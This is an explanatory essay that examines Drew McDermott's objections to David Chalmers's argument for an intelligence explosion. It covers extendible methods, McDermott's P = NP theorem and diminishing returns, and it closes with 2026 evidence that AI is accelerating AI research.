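# Drew McDermott's objections to David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

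## Chalmers's argument and the 2012 symposium

An intelligence explosion, also called the singularity, is a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that human-level artificial intelligence should lead to one within decades, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale University, responded in a six-page commentary in 2012 that the argument fails and that there is little reason to think superintelligence is possible. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers countered that McDermott had overlooked a definition and misunderstood the role of one of the argument's main concepts.

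McDermott (1949–2022) earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined Yale in 1976 and retired in 2018, according to the funeral home Beecher & Bennett's obituary, *Drew V. McDermott* (2022). Much of his research was on planning, in which a program works out which actions will bring about a goal. In *CONSCIENTIOUS Machines*, a notice for a talk he gave at Yale, the Rivendell Institute also credits him with seminal work on non-monotonic logic, a form of reasoning in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

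McDermott thought machines could have minds. In his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), he held that people have minds because their brains are computers that happen to consist of cells, and that silicon could carry out the same computations, as Varol Akman reports in *Reading McDermott* (2003). Akman's earlier review, also titled *Mind and Mechanism* (2002), reports that he also thought a robot could have conscious experience. His objections to Chalmers therefore did not start from the common view that machines cannot really think. In the first note of the 2010 article, Chalmers thanks McDermott for comments on it, so McDermott knew the argument before the symposium began.

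### Good's idea

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Chalmers spells out why this would repeat. Suppose people design a machine that is better at design than they are. It can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, provided that every machine does what it is capable of doing.

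A "speed explosion," an idea Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the new chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinite version, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. He also stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster, so his argument needs another source for gains in intelligence.

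### The three premises

Where Good has one leap, Chalmers has labelled steps. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each line of the argument carries the rider "absent defeaters":

1. AI will exist before long (the equivalence premise).
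2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after (the extension premise).
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means within the sum of these waits, which is still centuries. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 above one half.

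A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, and decisions to stop, such as a ban on research. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be almost empty if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater. A ceiling on intelligence doesn't count, because the systems would then lack the capacity itself, so an opponent who believes in such a ceiling has to reject one of the premises.

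Chalmers avoids some older disputes by defining intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, in terms of how a system behaves. The philosopher John Searle's objection that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind therefore does not affect the conclusion, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The argument also does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some exotic physical process, engineers might be able to use it too.

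Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine and that within centuries people will be able to emulate it, simulating its internal workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, which would produce AI. He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. By the time of his reply, he had given the evolutionary argument a secondary role because commentators had raised doubts about how complex evolution's route was and how much it depended on luck. The emulation argument is consistent with McDermott's own view of the brain as a computer.

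### From AI to AI+

The extension premise depends on how people first make AI. An extendible method is a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers claims that if AI exists, an extendible method will have produced it, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will yield AI+. He treats the second and third claims as following from the definition, so only the first needs defending.

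Some methods of creating intelligence clearly cannot be extended to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is also a poor candidate, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. This is a problem for Chalmers because emulation is his main support for the equivalence premise. He responds by allowing a method that cannot be extended, as long as it soon leads to one that can. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large clusters, and researchers could modify them or study them to learn how thinking works. Any of this might speed up the search for a better method.

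Chalmers is more optimistic about direct programming (writing the AI's program from scratch), machine learning, and artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Programmers have been able to improve almost every program, and he sees no reason for an AI to be an exception. Learning and evolutionary algorithms should likewise be open to refinement soon after they first succeed. Uziel Awret, the symposium's guest editor, writes in his opening essay, *Introduction* (2012), that McDermott disputed the extendibility of all three methods.

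An opponent could also argue that humans are already at a peak of intelligence, that they are at a local peak from which no easy path leads upward, or that they can create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities very plausible, mainly because it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to fall exactly at the human level.

The extension premise covers only the step from average human intelligence to somewhere above that of the most intelligent human. For the much larger step to AI++, Chalmers stops relying on extendible methods and returns to I. J. Good's argument.

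### From AI+ to AI++

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, whether human or machine. Call the difference in intelligence between them δ. One system counts as "significantly more intelligent" than another only if the gap between them is at least δ. For every later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is by definition a system that AIₙ created and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument for the amplification premise then has three lines:

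- (i) If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists.
- (ii) Whenever AIₙ exists, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too, absent defeaters.
- (iii) If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

Line (i) is true by definition, and the rest follows by mathematical induction, with AI₁ leading to AI₂, AI₂ to AI₃, and so on without end. For example, if AI₀ scores 100 on some scale and AI₁ scores 110, then δ is 10 and AIₙ scores at least 100 + 10n, which reaches 1,000 after 90 generations.

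Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. This answers a possible objection that steps of size δ might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. If each generation is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the one before, starting from the human level, 49 generations are enough to reach AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on line (ii). By definition, any AIₙ₊₁ is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, but the definition cannot ensure that an AIₙ₊₁ will ever exist. For that, Chalmers needs a claim about the world, namely that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then AIₙ can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. Since AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, the new system must be more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ, which makes it AIₙ₊₁.

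That claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his reply, he restated it as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, a gain of δ in intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and wrote that suggesting it may fail is "perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to resist". It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains shrink from one generation to the next, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

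Chalmers needs only one type of system that people can build and that can always build a better system of the same type; the thesis does not have to hold everywhere. The chain can also stop after a hundred generations, if a hundred steps of δ are enough to reach superintelligence. These concessions make the thesis easier to believe, but they are not evidence that any such type exists.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Repeated multiplication by 1.1 produces explosive growth on the original scale but only equal increments on its logarithm. Chalmers therefore admits only scales that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it leaves the thesis without a precise test, since intuition is a poor guide to whether one superhuman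 machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers offers a version of the argument that does not assume it is. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that people care about and that increases when G increases enough. The proportionality thesis becomes a condition on G: if one system exceeds another in G by some ratio, the best system it can create must exceed the best the other can create by at least that ratio. Repeated creation then increases G without limit, and H increases with it. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it did not also improve, say, the ability to do science, and Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question.

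The argument so far does not show that AI++ would arrive quickly, so Chalmers justifies the words "soon after" by separately assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Chalmers grants that the proportionality thesis raises real difficulties, but he thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is motivational, since people or the machines themselves may choose not to build successors. According to Awret, McDermott thought structural obstacles were more likely, where the ability to create ever more intelligent systems is missing or runs out.

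### The symposium and the faulty draft

Awret and Chalmers conceived the symposium at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published Chalmers's article, devoted two special issues to the 26 responses. McDermott's "Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers" appeared in the first, on pages 167–172 of volume 19, according to the contents list at Ingenta Connect. Chalmers's reply followed in number 7 of the same volume, on pages 141–167. He gave McDermott six paragraphs because he had so many commentators to answer. Imprint Academic later combined the special issues in a book, *The Singularity* (2016).

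Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who answered McDermott in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, report that the journal printed a faulty draft of his commentary because of a miscommunication between him and the editors. They recommend the corrected version he posted on his Yale web page. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, the online forum post that announced the first special issue, also links to the corrected text rather than the printed one. Chalmers does not say which version he quotes, so any slip he catches may be one McDermott had already corrected.

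This report takes McDermott's objections second-hand from Chalmers's quotations, Awret's summary, and the account by Muehlhauser and Salamon. Chalmers was a party to the dispute, and Muehlhauser and Salamon were defending their own case for an intelligence explosion. Awret had less at stake, but his summary is brief and sometimes inexact. For example, the *Introduction* compares the gap between AI++ and humans to the gap between humans and ants, whereas Chalmers used a mouse.

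## Can the methods that produce AI be extended?

McDermott disputed the step from AI to AI+ by questioning whether any method of making AI is extendible. An extendible method is one that people could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers needs only one such method, so an opponent has to cast doubt on all three of his candidates (direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution) and on whatever might replace them.

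### The three methods and the hardware

Awret gives few details of McDermott's objections to these methods. On direct programming, he reports only that McDermott thought it "may not be extendible" and that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher in the symposium, agreed. This doubt by itself does little to weaken Chalmers's argument. Chalmers counts Schmidhuber among the four commentators who wholeheartedly expected a singularity, because Schmidhuber thought his own designs for self-improving programs were well on the way to one. Chalmers himself doubted that direct programming would be the first method to produce AI.

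Awret's wording is firmer on artificial evolution, which he says in a footnote McDermott held to be not extendible. He suggests comparing some of McDermott's arguments with those of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who asked whether human-level intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck. Awret does not say whether McDermott's arguments were also about luck. If they were, they would count mainly against the equivalence premise, because they would make it less likely that artificial evolution could produce AI. The extension premise assumes that someone has already produced it.

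Awret gives no separate argument about machine learning, the method that people have since extended the most. In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at adding up a large collection of numbers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he admits he had not imagined that AI models would find mathematical proofs themselves within five years. Later that month, models at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

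This record is strong evidence against McDermott's doubt about machine learning, whatever its exact form. Systems built with the method once failed at arithmetic and have since solved problems that the best mathematicians had been unable to solve. AI+ requires more than that, since Chalmers defines it by intelligence in general, but the extension premise looks much more plausible than it did in 2012.

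According to Awret, McDermott also held that nothing guarantees that hardware can be extended, because there is no "smooth manifold" and breakthroughs in design are discontinuous and unpredictable. A smooth manifold is a mathematical space without breaks or sharp corners. If chip designs formed such a space, engineers could keep improving them through small changes. If progress depends on occasional breakthroughs instead, a long run of past improvements is a poor guide to when the next one will come. This weakens an argument that Chalmers offered alongside the three methods, that new technology soon makes every computing product obsolete and should do the same to the first AI.

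Chalmers did not answer McDermott's point about hardware in his reply. The point weakens his timing more than it weakens the step from AI to AI+, since unpredictable breakthroughs can still happen and "soon after" allows decades. Chalmers relies on fast hardware more directly for the timing of the next step, from AI+ to AI++. If chips stopped improving too early, the argument might still lead to AI++, but he would lose his reason for expecting it within decades.

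### How much extension is enough

Chalmers's reply deals with a more general objection to the claim that each AIₙ will create a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁. He reports McDermott as saying that the amplification premise relies on extendible methods, and that no method can be extended without limit.

Chalmers answers that McDermott is wrong about which step of the argument relies on extendible methods. They support the step from AI to AI+, where a small, finite extension is enough, but not the step from AI+ to AI++, which rests on the proportionality thesis. Suppose the average human scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the most intelligent human scores 200. A method that can never get past 210 still yields AI+. Further progress then depends on what a system at 210 can design, by whatever method it finds.

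The 2010 article supports him. Chalmers adds that he never expected one method to lead all the way from AI to AI++. More intelligent systems would probably keep developing new and better methods.

The reasoning that Chalmers attributes to McDermott also has a gap. Even if every method has a limit, there need not be a level of intelligence that no method can exceed, because each new method could have a higher limit than the last. To show that the sequence stops, McDermott would need to establish a limit on all possible methods or give a reason why the systems would fail to find new ones.

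In an online discussion with Muehlhauser, a reader of McDermott's commentary agreed that the general argument against extendible methods missed its target, but said that McDermott had also faulted Chalmers for not arguing that existing methods are extendible *enough*. Muehlhauser considered Chalmers's reply adequate, but it leaves this more modest complaint unresolved, because Chalmers explains how little extension he needs without showing that any existing method can provide it.

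Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems, and he takes this to guarantee AI+. But suppose that the first AI scores 100 and that people can easily improve the method until it produces a system that scores 115. The method seems to fit the definition, yet it has not yielded AI+. Chalmers could require an extendible method to reach AI+, but then he would have to show that the first AI will come from a method with that much room for improvement. His main support is people's record of improving earlier programs, which is good evidence that the method can be improved somewhat but much weaker evidence that it can be improved enough to reach AI+.

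Still, the gap between an average person and the most intelligent one is probably not very wide in engineering terms, since human brains span it without any change in their basic design. It would be surprising if a method reached the average human level and then stalled before the top of the human range, for the same reason that Chalmers finds it implausible that a limit would fall exactly at the human level. So McDermott's complaint, as the reader relayed it, is a fair criticism of how Chalmers argued in 2010, but it gives little reason to think the extension premise is false.

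### McDermott's P = NP theorem

McDermott also tried to rule out extendible methods altogether. In a separate 2012 note, *Theorem (informal statement)*, he argued that methods of the kind Chalmers describes can exist only if P = NP. If he was right, and P and NP are different, then direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are not extendible in Chalmers's sense.

P and NP are classes of problems with yes-or-no answers. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute, informally defines P as the problems that some algorithm can solve within a number of steps bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the input. For an input of size n, the bound might be n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed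 solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A smaller version of the task is to find 10 people who are all friends among a group of 30. A proposed answer is easy to check, since 10 people form only 45 pairs, but there are about 30 million possible groups. For 20 people among 60, there are 190 pairs to check and more than four quadrillion possible groups. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

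This problem, called clique, is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an algorithm can translate any other NP problem into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for clique would therefore provide one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. The same holds for tens of thousands of other problems, such as coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match.

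According to Muehlhauser and Salamon, McDermott connected this to AI by modeling an extendible method as a process that generates a series of programs, each an improvement on the last. Each program must be able to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable case of an NP-complete problem of a given size, and that size grows as a polynomial function of the number of improvements. In the friendship example, the tenth program might have to find the required group in every network of 100 people that contains one, and the hundredth program in every such network of 10,000.

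The following argument shows how powerful such a method would be, though McDermott's own proof may have taken a different route. To search a network of 10,000 people, a user would run a hundred rounds of improvement and give the network to the hundredth program. If that program failed to find the group, the group would not exist. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, provided that the rounds of improvement are quick and a single polynomial bounds the running time of all the programs. An NP-complete problem would then be in P, so P would equal NP. The argument requires the networks to keep growing, because there are only finitely many networks of any fixed size, and a program could store the answers for all of them.

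Muehlhauser and Salamon accept that P probably does not equal NP, but they deny that this matters, because an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. People cannot reliably solve large clique problems either. A brilliant physicist is no more able than anyone else to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, but people don't consider the physicist less intelligent because of it.

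McDermott's model is too demanding in two ways. It requires a program to solve every solvable case. If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for the clique problem will fail on some networks, but a program with that weakness could still be far better than people at science or at designing AI. The model also requires the improvements to continue forever, whereas Chalmers needs only enough of them to get from AI to AI+. The theorem may well be true of the methods McDermott defined, but those are not extendible methods in Chalmers's sense.

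P ≠ NP would be a more serious obstacle if designing a more intelligent system required solving the hardest cases of an NP-complete problem exactly. Neither Chalmers nor Muehlhauser and Salamon attribute that argument to McDermott, and engineers routinely improve programs without doing so.

McDermott apparently came to accept the rebuttal. Before the chapter came out, Muehlhauser wrote in the online discussion that he had sent the rebuttal to McDermott, who said he agreed with it. When another participant asked if he meant Chalmers, Muehlhauser confirmed that he meant McDermott. This is Muehlhauser's account of a private exchange, and the reported agreement covers only the P = NP argument. Muehlhauser said in the same discussion that the rebuttal did not answer everything he and Salamon disputed in McDermott's commentary.

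### Where P versus NP stands

On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". That autumn, AI models had produced two major results close to the problem, but neither settled it.

The first result concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false values to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm discovered by one of the company's Claude models. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but that does not make it polynomial. The function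 $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for example, meets the same condition and still eventually overtakes every polynomial.

OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time, and Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any effort. Even the faster of its two versions tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. Results about how running time grows in the long run can therefore be irrelevant to every problem that a real machine will face, which is also a reason not to draw conclusions about real AI systems from McDermott's theorem.

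The second result came in November, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The conjecture is the analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It has the same formula as the more familiar determinant, except that every term has a plus sign. Polynomially many additions and multiplications are enough to calculate the determinant, but Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number.

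Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, why this leaves the original problem open. Calculations limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a task that is hard for them might still be easy for an ordinary program. The proof provides no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the 3-SAT result, then raised it to 96% because of the new proofs.

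Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make McDermott's theorem a successful argument against Chalmers. Fortnow points out that the mathematical question and the practical one could have different answers. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while neural networks and programs for solving logical formulas "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In November, Fortnow wrote that people were already running out of real-world problems that would still require P = NP.

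## Do the gains shrink from one generation to the next?

McDermott also objected to the step from AI+ to AI++, in which each system creates a more intelligent successor. Chalmers quotes him as saying the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

Suppose that humans score 100 on some scale, that the first AI+ scores 110, and that each later increase is half as large as the one before. The next three systems score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every system is more intelligent than its creator and the line of successors never ends, but no system reaches 120. In general, if the first increase is d and each later one is r times the last, where r is less than 1, the increases never add up to more than d/(1 − r).

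McDermott is right that such a series has a limit, but the limit rules out superintelligence only if it is low enough. If each increase is 99.9% as large as the last, the limit in this example is 10,100, and the series passes 10,000 after about 4,600 generations. A score of 10,000 is 100 times the human score, the multiple Chalmers suggested for AI++.

### What the definition of δ achieves

Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, the minimum amount by which a new system must surpass its creator to count as the next in the series. In the example, δ is 10, so the system that scores 115 is not an AI₂, because it is only 5 points above its creator. McDermott's series is therefore not the one Chalmers was describing, in which each step is at least δ and the scores would rise without limit if the steps never ended.

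This protects the induction. But if the gains shrink as McDermott supposed, line (ii) of Chalmers's argument, that every AIₙ leads to an AIₙ₊₁, is already false when n is 1. The argument would then still be unsound, because of a false premise rather than a mistake in the reasoning.

Chalmers accepts that an opponent could question this premise, and says only that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so. This is fair, because the remark he quotes from McDermott describes what would happen if the gains shrank fast enough, without offering evidence that they would. But a definition can't show that the gains won't shrink that fast, so Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis.

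In his 2010 article, Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He gave the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then a 2.5% increase, and so on. The table compares that pattern with three others, taking the starting level as 1.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
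|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | about 13,800 | 49 |
| 1% every time | 1.10 | 2.70 | 463 |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ...) | 1.33 | 1.67 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

If the percentage gain halves each generation, the level approaches a limit of about 1.21. If the gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number, the level grows without limit, but very slowly. After n generations it is roughly 1.05 × n^0.1, so doubling the level takes about 1,024 times as many generations. The first doubling takes about 620 generations, and reaching 100 would take nearly two trillion years at one generation per second. Shrinking gains can therefore raise the level without limit and still be too slow to produce an intelligence explosion.

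The row for 1% is more encouraging for Chalmers. If the gains fell from 10% to 1% and then stayed there, his definition of δ would exclude the later systems, but he could repair the argument by choosing a smaller δ. He needs a minimum gain that every generation achieves until AI++ arrives. A low minimum would make the process longer, though. Fitting 463 generations into 30 years would require a new generation about every three and a half weeks.

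### Better designers and distant designs

Chalmers expects the gains to hold up mainly because small differences in design ability can produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, with an average person. The difference in ability was relatively small, he suggests, but it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10% increase in design ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation far more than 10% better.

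The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example cannot show that growth will stay fast through many rounds of improvement, because it comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that it equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries, he suggests, were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms seem right. The proportionality thesis requires designers whose products are better designers than they are, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

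Chalmers also considers the worry that AI might get stuck at a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse, even if much better designs exist elsewhere. "Hill-climbing", which means making small changes to a design and keeping those that help, stops at such a peak. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that none of the possible changes would help. For example, if a design has 20 independent features and each has an even chance of being impossible to improve, the chance that none can be improved is about one in a million. Real features interact, so this overstates the case, but it shows why having more features makes getting stuck less likely.

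Designers can also see a promising kind of design some distance away and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping." The jet engine is an example, since nobody could have reached it by making small changes to a propeller. In his reply, Chalmers complains that McDermott did not address this discussion.

Hill-leaping answers the worry about local peaks well, but it gives less support to the proportionality thesis. A designer who can leap does not have to stop at a peak, but the next leap may be smaller than the last, or the designer may not find it in time. McDermott's remark that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable fits this kind of progress quite well. Progress by leaps could go very far without a gain of δ in every generation.

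### The superteacher

A good test of the proportionality thesis came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who pointed out that I. J. Good's reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the suggestion into a parody, in which a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all the activities of teaching. Those activities include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and the resulting "teaching explosion" would leave present-day education far behind.

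This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers points to two possible flaws. It is far from clear that ordinary teacher training, or any simple extension of it, could produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching. The second claim is arguably false even of ordinary teachers, and the limits of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

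The first flaw corresponds to a doubt about producing AI+, and the second to a doubt about the proportionality thesis. The parody therefore shows that Good's form of reasoning is not enough by itself. Anyone who accepts the argument about machines but rejects the one about teachers has to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

Chalmers says that a defender could argue that AI design differs from teaching, but he does not develop the point. The most obvious difference is that a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, while a designer can change any part of a machine, including its size, its speed and the way it learns. A designer therefore does not face the limit that makes a teaching explosion implausible. But a designer who is 10% better may not design a machine that is 10% better, so the second flaw may still apply to Chalmers's own argument.

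### What McDermott granted

Chalmers reports that McDermott made two concessions, which narrow the dispute. McDermott granted that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, though it is unclear from Chalmers's wording whether he believed this or only accepted it for the sake of argument. He also said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible.

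Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if that minimum were even close to the maximum. The space of possible computations is vast, and evolution would have had to come near its limits by undirected search. This seems right, since a human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull small enough for birth, and engineers face neither constraint. But Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. Even if much more intelligent systems are possible, it doesn't follow that each generation could find the next one.

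Chalmers's last reply to McDermott does not depend on further gains in intelligence. Even if AI+ is the best that anyone can build, its owners could still run it faster and make many copies of it. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He writes that the difference between that being and a human is at least as large as that between a human and a dog, if not as large as that between a human and a mouse. With hundreds of AI+ systems in place of the geniuses, the difference would be larger still.

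Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the example requires systems that work about 158 million times as fast as people. Even at 1,000 times human speed, five years of thinking would take less than two days. But the Manhattan Project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. The comparison works best for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can do without waiting for physical processes.

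The reply is also in tension with Chalmers's own rule that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. He claims only that the result would be "quite close" to a singularity, and elsewhere in the reply he concedes that the instant Manhattan Project makes it hard to separate speed from intelligence. The reply is therefore an inadequate defense of the amplification premise, but it works much better as a reason to think that McDermott's objection matters less than it seems to. Even if intelligence leveled off at 1.21 times the starting level, a large population of such systems running at high speed could transform science.

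### Evidence for and against diminishing returns

Thorstad offers evidence that the gains will shrink. Good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent far more on research. Progress can also hit bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up. Thorstad adds that energy, money and the laws of physics also limit progress, and concludes that such an extraordinary claim about growth needs much stronger support than Chalmers gives it.

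The chip example can also support the other side, because chips improved exponentially for decades despite falling research productivity. Research effort grew fast enough to compensate, and in an intelligence explosion the AI systems themselves would supply the growing effort. Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who works on it. That is true, but the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' abilities.

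Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. Whether the gains are proportionate therefore depends on the choice of scale, which is also a problem for Chalmers.

By late 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had gathered direct evidence about AI's effect on AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic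 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Ben Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. That included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

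In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI had cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

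In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, which is less than Chalmers's argument requires.

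The METR result is strong evidence that AI can speed up the creation of better AI. It doesn't yet establish proportionate returns, because METR measured progress per year, and the proportionality thesis concerns the gain from one generation to the next. Suppose one system brings a 10% gain after a year, the next a 5% gain after three months, and the next a 2.5% gain after about three weeks, with the gains and intervals continuing to shrink in the same way. The annual rate of progress would roughly double each time, but progress would level off at 1.21 times the starting level within 16 months.

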